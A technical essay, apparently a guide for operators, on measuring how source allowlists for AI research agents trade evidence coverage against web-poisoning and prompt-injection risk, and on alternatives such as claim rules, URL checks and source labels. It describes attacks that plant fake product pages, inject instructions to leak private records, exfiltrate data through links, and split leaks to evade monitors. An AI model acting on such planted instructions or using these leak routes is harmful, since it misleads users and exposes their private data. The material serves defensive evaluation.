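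Judging 200 pages for every question would take a lot of work. Combining the excluded results of many questions before sampling takes much less, but it gives only an average recall for the whole set of questions, with no usable figure for any one of them. Webber also suggests dividing the documents into groups and sampling more heavily from those where relevant documents are more common. An operator might sample more pages from excluded journals and regulators than from shopping sites, then scale up the count from each group separately.

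### What to log

None of this is possible afterwards without a record of the run. OpenAI's programming interface shows how far a vendor's standard record goes:

| What to log | Why it is needed | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Every query, with its time and settings | To repeat the searches without the filter | Queries "usually (but not always)" |
| Every search result before filtering | To count what the filter removed | Not in the list of sources |
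| Each excluded result and the rule that excluded it | To draw the elusion sample | Not in the list of sources |
| Each page opened and the text received | To separate excluded evidence from neglected evidence | A record of pages opened, for reasoning models |
| Each page cited | To trace the report's claims | Yes |

OpenAI's `sources` field lists the URLs the model consulted, so it omits pages that the filter removed. An operator could see that a run used 30 permitted pages, but not whether the filter had removed 20 others or 2,000. The field also includes live feeds for sports, weather and finance under labels such as `oai-finance`, which an automatic comparison with a list of domains has to handle separately.

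If the vendor does not report excluded results, the operator can repeat the logged queries without the filter and keep the results from sites that are not on the list. The operator should do this immediately, because *DR Tulu* (2025) found that the same query returned noticeably different results even within a short interval, and the differences were larger a week later. In OpenAI's tool, the model writes the queries, so a repeat may not use exactly the same words. A separate search service would accept the exact words but may search a different index. To get a reliable count, the operator has to run the search and the filter in its own software and save the results before filtering them.

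## How can coverage and security exposure be evaluated together?

Researchers usually test how much an AI research system finds and how easily an attacker can mislead it in separate studies, with different questions. Luo and colleagues note in their survey that three of the main benchmarks of research ability, GAIA, BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, include no attacker. Their table of defences lists "coverage loss" as a known failure of excluding sources, but they give no figure for it.

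The survey also reviews nine security benchmarks and does not list coverage among the main metrics for any of them. Most measure how often an attack succeeds, how harmful the answers are or what private information leaks. A few also score the answer's quality. Dong and colleagues, for example, rate how useful an answer seems to the user, whether or not it is accurate.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with HAE-GEO, another of the nine. In this test, AI agents recommend consumer products while some of the pages they can find promote brands that do not exist. A language model then scores each answer's usefulness and the quality of its evidence from 0 to 2. The model sees the question, the answer and the material the agent saw, but not what the agent should have found, so it can't mark an answer down for lacking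 evidence that a source list kept out.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* comes close to a joint test. The Cornell Tech researchers compared reports produced with and without a blocklist of eight user-generated sites. Their automated judge rated coverage as one of four qualities, though again without a list of expected findings. They report no attack success rate with the blocklist on, but it would have been zero by design because all their altered pages were on blocked sites.

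Coverage and security affect each other, so combining the results of separate studies isn't enough. In Luo and colleagues' simulated product research, the attacker invented a quality measure on which the target product led. The target came first in 16% of reports when the web copy held 18 ordinary pages on a product category, and in 28% when it held only 6. The rate rose for two of the three models (from 22.5% to 47.5% for Qwen3.8-Flash) and stayed at 30% for Kimi-K3. An allowlist that removes ordinary pages but leaves an altered one could have the same effect, so an operator needs to measure attack success under each list rather than assume that allowing fewer sites reduces it.

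### What web filters showed in 2002

In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) measured both the control gained and the coverage lost by filtering one collection of sites. They tested seven filtering products, six of them common in American schools and libraries. PBS (2002) reported that 73% of schools already used such filters.

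The researchers ran 24 searches for health information and 6 for pornography, imitating a teenager's searches. They sorted the 3,987 results into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others, and then checked which ones each product blocked at two or three settings. The averages were:

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
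| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

Going from the least restrictive setting to the moderate one blocked another 3.6 percentage points of the health sites and 3 points of the pornographic sites. Going from moderate to the strictest blocked another 19 points of the health sites but only 1 more point of the pornographic sites. In the study's sample, that second step blocks about 470 more health sites and about 5 more pornographic ones. Because the published percentages are rounded, the number of additional pornographic sites could be anywhere from almost none to about 10, but the trade-off is poor even at 10.

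The setting affected how much was blocked more than the brand of software did. At the least restrictive setting, the products blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites overall, but about 10% of those that came up for some searches on safe sex, condoms and homosexuality. The Advocate (2002) reported that the blocked sites included one from the CDC on sexually transmitted diseases and one from the FDA on birth control. Both agencies are on OpenAI's sample allowlist.

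The study counted blocked sites but didn't measure what information users could no longer find. A teenager who can't open one page on diabetes may find the same facts on another. The study also tested a fixed set of sites, but an attacker can move to a site the filter permits. A test of research systems has to account for both problems.

### One test with two scores

The test compares several versions, or arms, of the same system. The arms differ only in the sites they may use:

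| Arm | Permitted sites |
|---|---|
| Open web | All |
| Blocklist | All except sites where the public can post |
| Large allowlist | 200 sites |
| Medium allowlist | 50 of those 200 |
| Small allowlist | 5 of those 50 |

Each allowlist contains the next smaller one, so apart from chance, any difference in results between two of them comes from the sites the larger one adds.

The questions, the model, its settings and the search budget stay the same in every condition. Bi and colleagues gave every agent at most ten rounds before it had to answer. They also stored each condition's searches and pages separately. This separation matters when testing source lists, because a restricted run that can read pages saved by an open run is no longer restricted. The filter should also act at the same step as in the real product, because the step affects whether other pages replace the ones it removes.

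Next, the operator needs an attack that harms nobody. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 that published fake reviews and rankings of an invented fitness tracker called Apollo-9. Several chatbots then recommended the product, but the fake pages were on the real web, where shoppers could read them too.

The Cornell Tech researchers avoided this by altering results inside their own test software, which added the planted text only when a search returned the chosen page. A test of source lists also needs the planted text to depend on what the search returns, because a list works mainly by changing which pages come back. Dong and colleagues always add their bad page to the first search's results, so an operator who reuses their cases would have to give each bad page a web address and filter it like any other result.

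Tests on a closed collection of pages are easier to repeat. Bi and colleagues used 72,039 ordinary pages and added 770 altered ones, with the same number at each of three levels of sophistication: a bare claim, a claim worked into a natural-looking guide, and a claim with apparent support from ratings and certificates. But a closed collection uses its own ranking software, which may return different pages than a commercial search engine would. Luo and colleagues suggest using frozen copies of the web and letting testers change the ranking software.

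### Where to put the altered pages

The choice of altered pages can decide the result. If they are all on Reddit and the allowlist excludes Reddit, the allowlist scores zero, even if an outsider could easily edit a page on one of the permitted sites. The operator should therefore run the attack in two ways. In the first, every arm faces the same altered pages. In the second, the operator alters the publicly writable page that each arm retrieved most often in its clean runs. If an arm never retrieves a publicly writable page, zero is its correct score for the second attack.

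Testing only with attacks from published research would also make an allowlist look safer than it is. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, 23 assume an attacker who publishes new pages, and only 3 consider one who edits existing pages on other people's sites. An allowlist stops most attacks that rely on new pages but few that edit existing ones. The test should still include new pages, because *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) found that the dominant attack on several systems only required the attacker to publish more cheap pages, without taking over a high-authority site.

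Before scoring, the operator should check that each attack can succeed. Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if a baseline agent failed with the bad page and behaved properly without it. The runs used for this check should not count towards the results. Otherwise, the open arm will look worse than it is, because the operator picked cases on which it had already failed.

### Scoring each question

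Each question gets a coverage score from the clean runs, such as the share of essential findings that reach the report, and an attack score from the runs with altered pages. Giving the promoted product a distinctive fictional name makes the attack easy to detect, but the operator should count endorsements rather than mentions, because a report may name the product to warn against it. Bi and colleagues count any positive framing as an endorsement, even "worth considering".

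Their main measure would be misleading for source lists, though, because it measures success only among exposed runs. A list that halves exposure can halve the number of corrupted reports and leave this measure unchanged. The operator should also report exposure and success over all runs.

A simulated attack covers only the pages that the tester thought of, so it is also useful to count how many of the pages each arm reads could have come from an outsider. This is often unclear. In *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, Wang and colleagues handle unclear cases by reporting a range. The low end is the share of records known to break the rules, and the high end adds all the unclear ones. If outsiders can write 5 of 50 pages and the authorship of another 10 is unclear, the range is 10% to 30%.

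### How many runs?

Both scores vary from run to run, so each question needs several runs in each arm. Five arms, two copies of the web (clean and altered) and three repeats come to 30 runs per question, or 12,000 for 400 questions. Luo and colleagues reduced the computation by reusing the model's responses from the clean run until an altered page appeared, since the two runs are identical up to that point.

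Since every arm answers the same questions, the operator can subtract one arm's score from another's on each question, after averaging the repeats, and then average the differences. With *n* questions, an average difference *d̄* and a standard deviation *s* of the differences, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Some questions are hard in every arm, and the subtraction removes that variation in difficulty. If coverage has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions in each arm and a correlation of 0.7 between arms, *s* is 15.5 points. With 100 questions, the interval is ±3.0 points. Giving each arm its own 100 questions would widen it to ±5.5 points.

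Measuring attack success takes more questions than measuring coverage because successful attacks are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds on 3% of questions under a blocklist and 1% under an allowlist. With 100 questions and one run per question under each policy, that is 3 successes under the blocklist and 1 under the allowlist. Even if the allowlist's one success is on a question where the attack also succeeds under the blocklist, the interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. With 400 questions (12 successes and 4), the interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points. Building a reference set for 400 questions is a lot of work, so an operator might score attacks on all 400 and coverage on 100 of them.

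*Agent-Fence* (2026), also one of the nine benchmarks, estimates each attack's success rate from at least 30 runs. That may be enough for its purpose of flagging attacks that succeed at least 30% of the time. But 30 runs without a success are consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%, so a test of this size could not distinguish the blocklist from the allowlist.

The operator should also report results by topic. With Co-STORM and one altered page per topic, the Cornell Tech researchers' fictional item appeared in 89% of exposed reports on brunch restaurants, 30% on cryptocurrency and 14% on product comparisons. For weight-loss supplements, no run retrieved the altered page. Each topic had only 16 questions on average, so the percentages are imprecise, but an overall average would describe none of these topics well. Before seeing any results, the operator should also group the questions by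 how much harm a wrong answer could do.

### How much coverage is one attack worth?

Suppose the test gives these invented results:

| Arm | Coverage | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | 80% | 6% |
| Blocklist | 74% | 3% |
| Allowlist | 48% | 1% |

No arm is best on both scores, so choosing one means deciding how bad a successful attack is compared with missing evidence. One way is to give attacks a weight *w* and calculate

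$$\text{loss} = w \times \text{attack success} + (1 - \text{coverage})$$

A report that misses everything has a loss of 1, so *w* is the number of such reports that are as bad as one report an attacker has corrupted. The losses are 0.20 + 0.06*w* for the open web, 0.26 + 0.03*w* for the blocklist and 0.52 + 0.01*w* for the allowlist.

The blocklist beats the open web when the weight *w* is above 2 (0.03*w* > 0.06), and the allowlist beats the blocklist when *w* is above 13 (0.02*w* > 0.26). Over 1,000 questions, switching from the blocklist to the allowlist prevents 20 successful attacks but loses as much evidence as 260 empty reports would, or 13 empty reports for each attack prevented.

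An operator who can't name an exact weight may still know whether it is above or below 13. But that threshold is uncertain. If the attack rates come from 400 questions, the difference in attack rate between the blocklist and the allowlist could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 points. This puts the threshold between about 8 and 41, before accounting for any uncertainty in the coverage figures.

The same calculation works for the web filters if we treat blocked health sites as missing evidence and unblocked pornography as successful attacks. The moderate setting is better than the least restrictive one if unblocked pornography counts more than 1.2 times as much as blocked health sites (3.6/3), but the strictest setting is better than the moderate one only if unblocked pornography counts more than 19 times as much.

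### Most real questions meet no attack

The 6% in the example comes from a test in which somebody has attacked every question. In real use, a source list lowers coverage on every question but prevents harm only where an attacker has been at work. If *q* is the share of real questions that someone has attacked, the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = w \times q \times \text{attack success} + (1 - \text{coverage})$$

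and both thresholds must be divided by *q*:

| Share of questions attacked | Blocklist beats open web above | Allowlist beats blocklist above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 13 |
| 10% | 20 | 130 |
| 1% | 200 | 1,300 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 13,000 |

At 1%, the allowlist is worth using only if one corrupted report is at least as bad as 1,300 empty ones. That might be true for a report that sets a drug dose, but hardly for one that recommends a restaurant.

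Nobody knows *q* for most topics. At the Common Crawl figure of eight planted instructions per million URLs, a run that reads 30 random pages would have a 0.02% chance of encountering one. But research systems read pages that rank well, which are the ones an attacker wants. The figure also includes many harmless instructions and leaves out content poisoning. For medical supplements, where forum moderators have already seen attempts, *q* may be far higher. Allowlists can also change *q*, because when many companies share one, every publicly writable page on it becomes a better target. An operator should therefore estimate *q* separately for each topic and check whether the choice of list would stay the same if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

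### When a single weight is the wrong tool

Weighting coverage against security in a single score lets enough extra coverage make up for any number of successful attacks. That is reasonable when someone can correct a bad report later, but not when the harm is irreversible, for example when a report triggers a payment or a change of treatment before anyone checks it.

For such uses, the operator can set a maximum attack rate and choose the arm with the best coverage among those below it. The upper end of the confidence interval, not just the measured rate, should be below the maximum. When no attack succeeds in *n* independent runs, the upper 95% limit is about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 1% takes 300 runs without a successful attack, and below 0.01% takes 30,000. If the operator needs a rate that low, it is more practical to stop the system from making payments at all.

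A maximum attack rate should be paired with a minimum coverage, because a system that retrieves nothing would meet any limit on attacks. In a study of agents that search stored conversations, Wang and colleagues compared search methods only once each had found the same share of the required evidence, and they assigned the maximum loss of 1 to any method that never reached that share. The minimum has to be realistic. When the target was 80% of the evidence in the top 20 results, even their better method reached it on only 31% of queries. In the invented example, a minimum coverage of 70% rules out the allowlist, and a maximum attack rate of 2% rules out the other two arms. An operator who needs to meet both limits has no acceptable list and would have to change something else about the system.

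Private data needs a separate score, because search queries can leak it whichever sites the list permits. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) counts the research questions, private answers and other true facts about the company's documents that an observer could infer from the queries. The score has to cover a complete run, because queries that look harmless individually can reveal private information together. Adding it to the same loss would also mix up different people's interests, since more complete reports for other users do not compensate a patient whose records have leaked.

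### Choosing the list one site at a time

Where a weight is appropriate, it also gives a rule for building the list. Adding a site lowers the loss if the coverage it adds, divided by the attack success it adds, is greater than *w* (or *w* × *q*, after correcting for how many questions are attacked).

Suppose a reference set on semaglutide has 20 findings, numbered 1 to 20, and four candidate sites carry some of them. The findings and attack rates here are invented. The last three columns give points of coverage gained per point of attack success added:

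| Site | Findings | Added attack success | At the start | After PubMed | After the European agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 1–10 | 0.2 points | 250 | – | – |
| European Medicines Agency | 11–14 | 0.1 points | 200 | 200 | – |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | 6–12 | 0.2 points | 175 | 50 | 0 |
| Reddit | 15–18 | 2.0 points | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The operator adds the site with the highest ratio, recalculates, and repeats. PubMed comes first and the European agency second. ClinicalTrials.gov carries seven findings, more than the European agency, but PubMed and the European agency together already cover all seven. Reddit adds four findings that no other site carries, at a much higher risk, so it belongs on the list only if the weight is below 10. A ranking of sites by reputation would not show the overlap with ClinicalTrials.gov or the findings unique to Reddit.

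Adding a site can make attacks succeed less often, because its pages may contradict a planted claim. When the added attack success is negative, the operator should add the site regardless of its ratio.

This step-by-step method is called greedy selection, and in one case mathematics limits how badly it can do. Suppose the only restriction is that the list may have *k* sites, and each step adds the site with the most new findings. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. At any step, the *k* sites of the best list would together close the whole gap between current and best coverage, so at least one of them closes 1/*k* of it. After *k* steps, the remaining gap is at most

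$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the best coverage. For a list of five sites, that is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, so greedy selection reaches at least 67% of what the best five sites would.

The guarantee does not hold when sites are chosen by their ratio of findings to risk under a limit on total risk. Suppose the limit is 2 points of attack success. One site adds 1 finding for 0.01 points, and another adds 50 findings for 2 points. The first has the better ratio (100 findings per point against 25), so it is added first. The second then no longer fits, and the list yields 1 finding instead of 50. The operator can catch this by comparing the list with the best single site that fits within the limit.

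The proof also assumes that a site never adds more to a longer list than to a shorter one. Linked documents break this assumption. For example, a regulator's page may name a study on a university site that the system would never find without the name. Neither site alone adds the study's findings, but the two together do. Suppose the list is limited to two sites, the linked pair carries 10 findings, and a third site carries 1. Greedy selection takes the third site first, because neither linked site adds anything by itself, and finishes with 1 finding out of a possible 10. If the pair carried 1,000 findings, greedy selection would still finish with 1, so no fixed percentage can be guaranteed.

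For a short list, an operator can avoid the problem by trying every combination. There are 142,506 ways to choose 5 sites from 30, and a computer can quickly calculate reachable recall for each, provided someone has recorded which findings depend on pages from more than one site. Choosing 10 sites from 100 gives about 17 trillion combinations, which is too many to try. In that case, the operator can treat each known linked pair as a single item that takes up two places on the list.

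With either method, evaluators should test the chosen list on new questions before relying on its scores, because a list picked for covering 100 particular questions well will usually cover the next 100 less well.

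## What can be used instead of a strict allowlist?

An operator who finds that an allowlist removes too much evidence can try six other controls. Most of them guard against either false content or leaks of private data, seldom both:

| Alternative | Evidence still available | Protection against leaks | Protection against false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred list | Nearly all | None | Slight |
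| Wide search, strict rules for claims | Whatever a trusted source carries, on any site | None | Good for facts, weaker for framing |
| Public-index check | Nearly all, except very new or made-to-order pages | Good | None |
| Separate public and private requests | The whole public web | Good | None |
| Cached pages | Whatever the store holds, at its age | Good against the visited site | None on average |
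| Source labels | All | None | Slight |

The ratings are rough. Only the labels have been tested directly against an attack, and the other ratings are based largely on reasoning and on experiments that researchers ran for other purposes.

### A preferred list

A preferred list puts no finding out of reach, because the rest of the web stays open.

It also does little to keep bad pages out. When Einarsson and colleagues added a list of trusted sites to the prompt in the Icelandic test, citations to other sites fell by only about a fifth. If exposure to altered pages fell by as much, the share of Co-STORM reports that named the planted item in the Cornell Tech test would drop from 31% to about 25%. A software setting may steer more strongly than a prompt, but OpenAI gives no figure for the effect of ChatGPT's setting.

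A preferred list can help an attacker who edits a page on a preferred site, because the planted text also gets the extra weight. Luo and colleagues point out the same flaw in systems that score sources by authority. Operators should therefore leave publicly writable sites off a preferred list. This loses much less coverage than leaving them off an allowlist, since the system can still reach them.

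ChatGPT also lets users change the permitted sources while the research is running. A user could start with a strict list and expand it when evidence seems to be missing, but a restricted run gives few signs of such gaps.

### Wide search with strict rules for claims

One alternative is to let the system read anything but allow only certain kinds of sources to support claims in the report. The system can use lower-trust pages to find sources it can cite. For example, if a forum post mentions a European warning about semaglutide and eyesight, the system searches for the warning, opens the European Medicines Agency's announcement and cites that instead of the post.

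A rule about citations alone won't achieve this, because an uncited page can still shape the argument. A safer design gives the writing model only the passages that qualify. In the notation from the first section, the searching model sees the full pool of evidence *D*, while the report depends on a smaller one:

$$r = f_{\theta}(q, \mathcal{D}_{\text{claim}}), \qquad \mathcal{D}_{\text{claim}} \subseteq \mathcal{D}$$

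The rule can admit sources by type, such as regulators, trial registries and journals, so the European agency qualifies even if nobody listed it. The system also keeps search terms, such as "sarcopenia", that it finds on lower-trust pages. It still loses findings that appear only on those pages, such as patients' own descriptions of weakness. An operator could add an exception that allows forum posts as evidence of what patients report, but not of how common a side effect is.

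The rule also needs a check that the cited passage supports the claim. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that found citations fully supported only about half the sentences in AI search engines' answers. An altered page on a trusted site would also pass this check.

A pointer can mislead the system without supplying any facts. In the simulated product research by Luo and colleagues, some planted pages only praised the attacker's product. The models cited such pages in at least 98% of runs but recommended the product in at most 6%, because other pages contradicted the praise. Planted pages that introduced a made-up measure of quality had far more influence, and the measure appeared in at least 96% of reports. When ordinary pages were plentiful, the system reached the evidence for the measure through its own follow-up searches in 53% of runs. A rule that claims need a trusted source should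 therefore also cover the criteria used in a comparison, including measures of quality. Luo and colleagues did not test such a rule.

The rule also does not reduce exposure to prompt injection, since the searching model still reads hostile pages. An operator can limit the damage by letting only a few items, such as a trial number or the title of an official notice, pass from a lower-trust page to the next step, and by having software check their format. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, recommends a similar format check on the requests a model sends to its tools.

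### Opening only addresses that are already public

OpenAI protects against leaks by checking the exact web address instead of the site. Its crawler builds an index of public addresses without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens a page automatically, software looks for the address in that index. An address an attacker has made up to carry a user's private data is unlikely to be there. If the address is missing, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and asks for approval. According to OpenAI, the same safeguard covers searches and page visits in deep research.

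This check loses much less coverage than an allowlist, because any page the crawler has found is available. It probably loses pages published in the last few hours and addresses that a site creates on request, such as the results of a database search for a drug label. OpenAI does not say how often the check blocks a useful page.

The check does not block false content. An altered Reddit thread has a public address, so it passes. OpenAI acknowledges this and does not promise that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

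Some leaks also remain possible. The security blog Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* praises OpenAI's openness about the method. But according to a summary of the post on daily.dev, an article aggregator for software developers, an attacker could still spell out private data through the choice of indexed pages the agent opens. This takes more effort than putting the data in one address. The blogger suggests caching pages and refusing repeat visits to the same address as further obstacles.

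Willison reported in July 2026 that an attack had used Anthropic's fetch tool to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then tightened its rule about addresses by stopping the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched. This blocks the attack, but the system must now search for each linked page, which may break some of the chains of evidence described earlier. Anthropic's developer documentation lists links from earlier fetches as permitted, so the change may apply only to some of its products.

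### Keeping public research and private data apart

OpenAI advises developers who work with sensitive data to split the job into two requests. The first researches the public web without access to the private data, and the second can read the private data but has no web access. In a question about semaglutide, the first request would collect trial results and warnings, and the second would compare them with the patient's medical records.

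OpenAI illustrates the danger with a sales agent that reads a customer's record and then searches the web. Hidden instructions on a web page cause the agent to copy the record into its next search query.

Private data can also leak without an attacker. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* quotes a notice that ChatGPT may use information from connected apps, such as email, in its web searches. The post adds that a research run often takes more than ten minutes, and nobody checks what it sends during that time. With OpenAI's deep research models, developers can't require a person to approve each request to a connected data source.

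The first request can use the entire web, so the method loses no public evidence directly. But its searches can't draw on the private data. If the records show that the patient already has an eye disease, the first request gives the system no reason to look closely at eye risks. The user can fix this by asking about "patients with an existing eye disease", which reveals little about who the patient is.

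The first report also brings text from untrusted pages into the second request. Planted instructions can't make the second request contact a website, but they might lead the model to write private data into a link. The data leaves when somebody clicks the link or software loads it as an image. OpenAI therefore tells developers to screen links before anyone opens them. It also warns that a malicious connected server can take anything in the model's context, so the second request should use only data sources that the operator runs or has audited.

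Separating the two requests does not make the public research more accurate. If the findings from the first request include a planted claim, the second request will apply that claim to the patient.

### Cached pages

A system can also read stored copies of pages instead of fetching them live. Its requests then go to the store rather than the website, so an attacker's server can't log them, although the store's operator still sees them. OpenAI's web search documentation lists a setting that controls live access.

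It is tempting to think that old copies also protect against recent tampering. On average they don't. Suppose a planted edit stays on a forum page for 3 days before a moderator removes it, and the store takes a new copy every 30 days. The chance that the store copies the page during those 3 days is 3/30, or 10%. But a store that does so goes on serving the edit for 30 days. The expected exposure is

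$$\frac{3}{30} \times 30 = 3 \text{ days}$$

which is the same as on the live page. Caching makes exposure rarer but longer, and the edit outlives the moderator's correction.

Comparing copies of a page works better. If the system uses only text that appears in two copies taken a week apart, it excludes any single edit that lasts less than a week. It also ignores anything less than a week old, which may be acceptable for drug trials but not for news.

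Stored copies may also help detect when a website recognises a research system's requests and shows it different text from what people see. Luo and colleagues warn that this can happen, and suggest fetching cited pages again from an independent location and comparing the results. A copy made by another party's crawler could serve the same purpose, unless the site recognised that crawler too.

### Labelling where each passage came from

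In the last alternative, software labels each passage with its origin, and the model is supposed to take the label into account. This doesn't change what the system can read or cite.

Luo and colleagues tested one kind of label in their 3,520 simulated runs. The label marked pages that the system had found by following up a term that only one site had mentioned, and the researchers told the models not to let such pages determine their conclusion. The runs covered 20 product categories, each with a known best product, and used invented brands so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Without defences, the attacker's product became the top pick in 16 to 28% of runs, depending on the number of ordinary pages.

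They compared this with three other defences. The results below combine two models and both amounts of ordinary material, with 160 runs behind each figure:

| Defence | Attacker's product chosen | Best product chosen, under attack | Best product chosen, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Detecting planted instructions | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Keeping searches close to the original question | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
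| Source labels | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |
| Prompting the model to verify claims | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |

The detector had no effect because the planted pages contained no instructions, though it raised token use by about 69%. Filtering out searches that strayed from the original question failed because the harmful searches looked too much like legitimate ones. The filter dropped 39% of the searches for the made-up measure and 9% of normal searches.

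The labels prevented eight wrong recommendations and caused none, which is unlikely to be chance, and they did no harm in runs without an attack. But they applied in only 21% of the attacked runs. When the attacker had a second site mention the same measure, the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time with labels and 18.8% without them, a difference that could well be chance. Counting sites is a poor test of independence because an attacker can easily add more. Luo and colleagues suggest looking at links between publishers, page histories and when a claim first appeared.

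Prompting the models to verify claims stopped more attacks, but largely because they gave fewer recommendations. Even without an attack, they recommended nothing in 12.5% of runs. Suppose an operator has 10,000 questions and attackers target 1% of them. At the rates in the table, verification would prevent about 11 bad recommendations (100 × 0.112) and lose the right answer on about 1,370 questions that attackers had not targeted (9,900 × 0.138). Users can at least notice a missing recommendation more easily than a wrong one.

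The choice of model mattered more than the labels. Across both settings, the attacker's product came first in 35% of runs with Qwen3.8-Flash and 5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Labels reduced Qwen's rate only to 27.5%. Every DeepSeek report mentioned the made-up measure, but it rarely determined the ranking.

These results show how the defences fail, but they don't predict how often they would fail in commercial products, because one model wrote all the ordinary pages, the search engine was simple, and each run had only three rounds of searching. The label was also narrower than many operators would have in mind, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plain note such as "forum post" or "regulator" would help.

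### When a strict list is still the better choice

A strict list makes most sense when the system has to handle private data and web pages in the same run. *The Framing Gap* (2026) identifies three ingredients of a leak: a secret in the model's working text, untrusted content, and a way to act on the outside world. Handling private data and web pages in separate requests removes the danger because no request combines all three. But some work is hard to split, for example when a lawyer's next search depends on what the system has just read in a client's files. In such cases, a strict list on both searching and fetching reduces two of the ingredients, because less untrusted text comes in and fewer outside servers can receive data.

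Telling the model to protect the secret is a poor substitute. In *The Framing Gap*, attacks that presented the leak as part of the task succeeded 31.9% of the time when the prompt included a confidentiality rule and 38.1% when it didn't. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the rule may have had no effect. ChatGPT itself leaked nothing in 48 trials, while the model that developers use leaked in up to 100% of trials. The paper's results don't show what caused the difference, and 48 trials without a leak are consistent with a true leak rate of about 6%.

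Checking the finished answer doesn't work well either. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an assistant that automatically previews links. The attacks made it send an unintended request about 89% of the time, and checks on the written answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Splitting the private data across several requests made the attack less reliable, but it can defeat a monitor that looks at each request separately. Limits on what the software can send don't depend on detecting the attack. OpenAI now offers such limits to ordinary users in Lockdown Mode, which Willison describes as restricting outbound requests that could carry private data.

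A second reason to use a strict list is high stakes, for example when someone will use the report to set a drug dose. The list should contain only pages written by a site's own staff. But a strict list can also exclude a page with an important warning, and missing that warning can harm a patient just as a false claim can. I would therefore also run the system without the list, with no access to private data and no ability to take actions, and have a qualified person read both reports.

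 The open run can reveal a warning that the list excluded, and the reader can confirm it before anyone acts.

### Running a strict list

An operator that keeps a strict list should log the results that the filter removes. OpenAI stores requests and tool calls for 30 days when storage is on, so an operator that reviews its list every three months needs to keep its own copy of these records. The most useful figure is the number of different questions for which an excluded site appeared in the results. A site that appears for 40 of 200 questions should be reviewed before one that appears 40 times in a single run.

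Frequency alone doesn't show that a site is useful, so someone should also read a monthly sample of the removed pages, pooled across questions, using the elusion method described earlier.

A person should decide whether to admit a site. The model can suggest candidates, but it has just read their pages, and a planted page could contain text meant to persuade it to recommend the site. Before approving a site, the reviewer should check who can publish on it, whether the research system can open its pages, and whether a permitted site already has the same findings. Admitting one section of a site is often enough. Users also need a quick way to request a source, or they will take their questions to an unrestricted tool.

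Sites change after approval, so the list needs a review date. A publisher may open its pages to comments, sell its domain or start blocking AI programs. So many reputable news publishers have begun asking AI programs to stay away that a list from 2023 could have lost many of its usable sources without anyone editing it. OpenAI recommends periodic log reviews to check where data is going, and reviewers can remove dead entries and consider new ones at the same time.

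Finally, the report should print the list and its known gaps. ChatGPT's reports include the sources used and a history of the research, but a reader also needs to know what the system was not allowed to use. For the semaglutide question, a notice might read:

> The search for this report covered only PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the WHO, the CDC and the FDA, using the allowlist dated 1 October. It did not cover European regulators, full journal articles or patient forums. The filter removed 340 results. Reviewers read 100 of them and found 3 relevant. Two permitted pages did not open.

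The figures are invented, but a reader could use them to estimate that the filter removed about 10 relevant pages (340 × 0.03). Software should insert the notice from the log, because a model writing it from memory could leave out a gap or invent one. If the report is public, attackers can also learn from the notice which sites the system trusts, which is another reason to keep publicly writable pages off the list.
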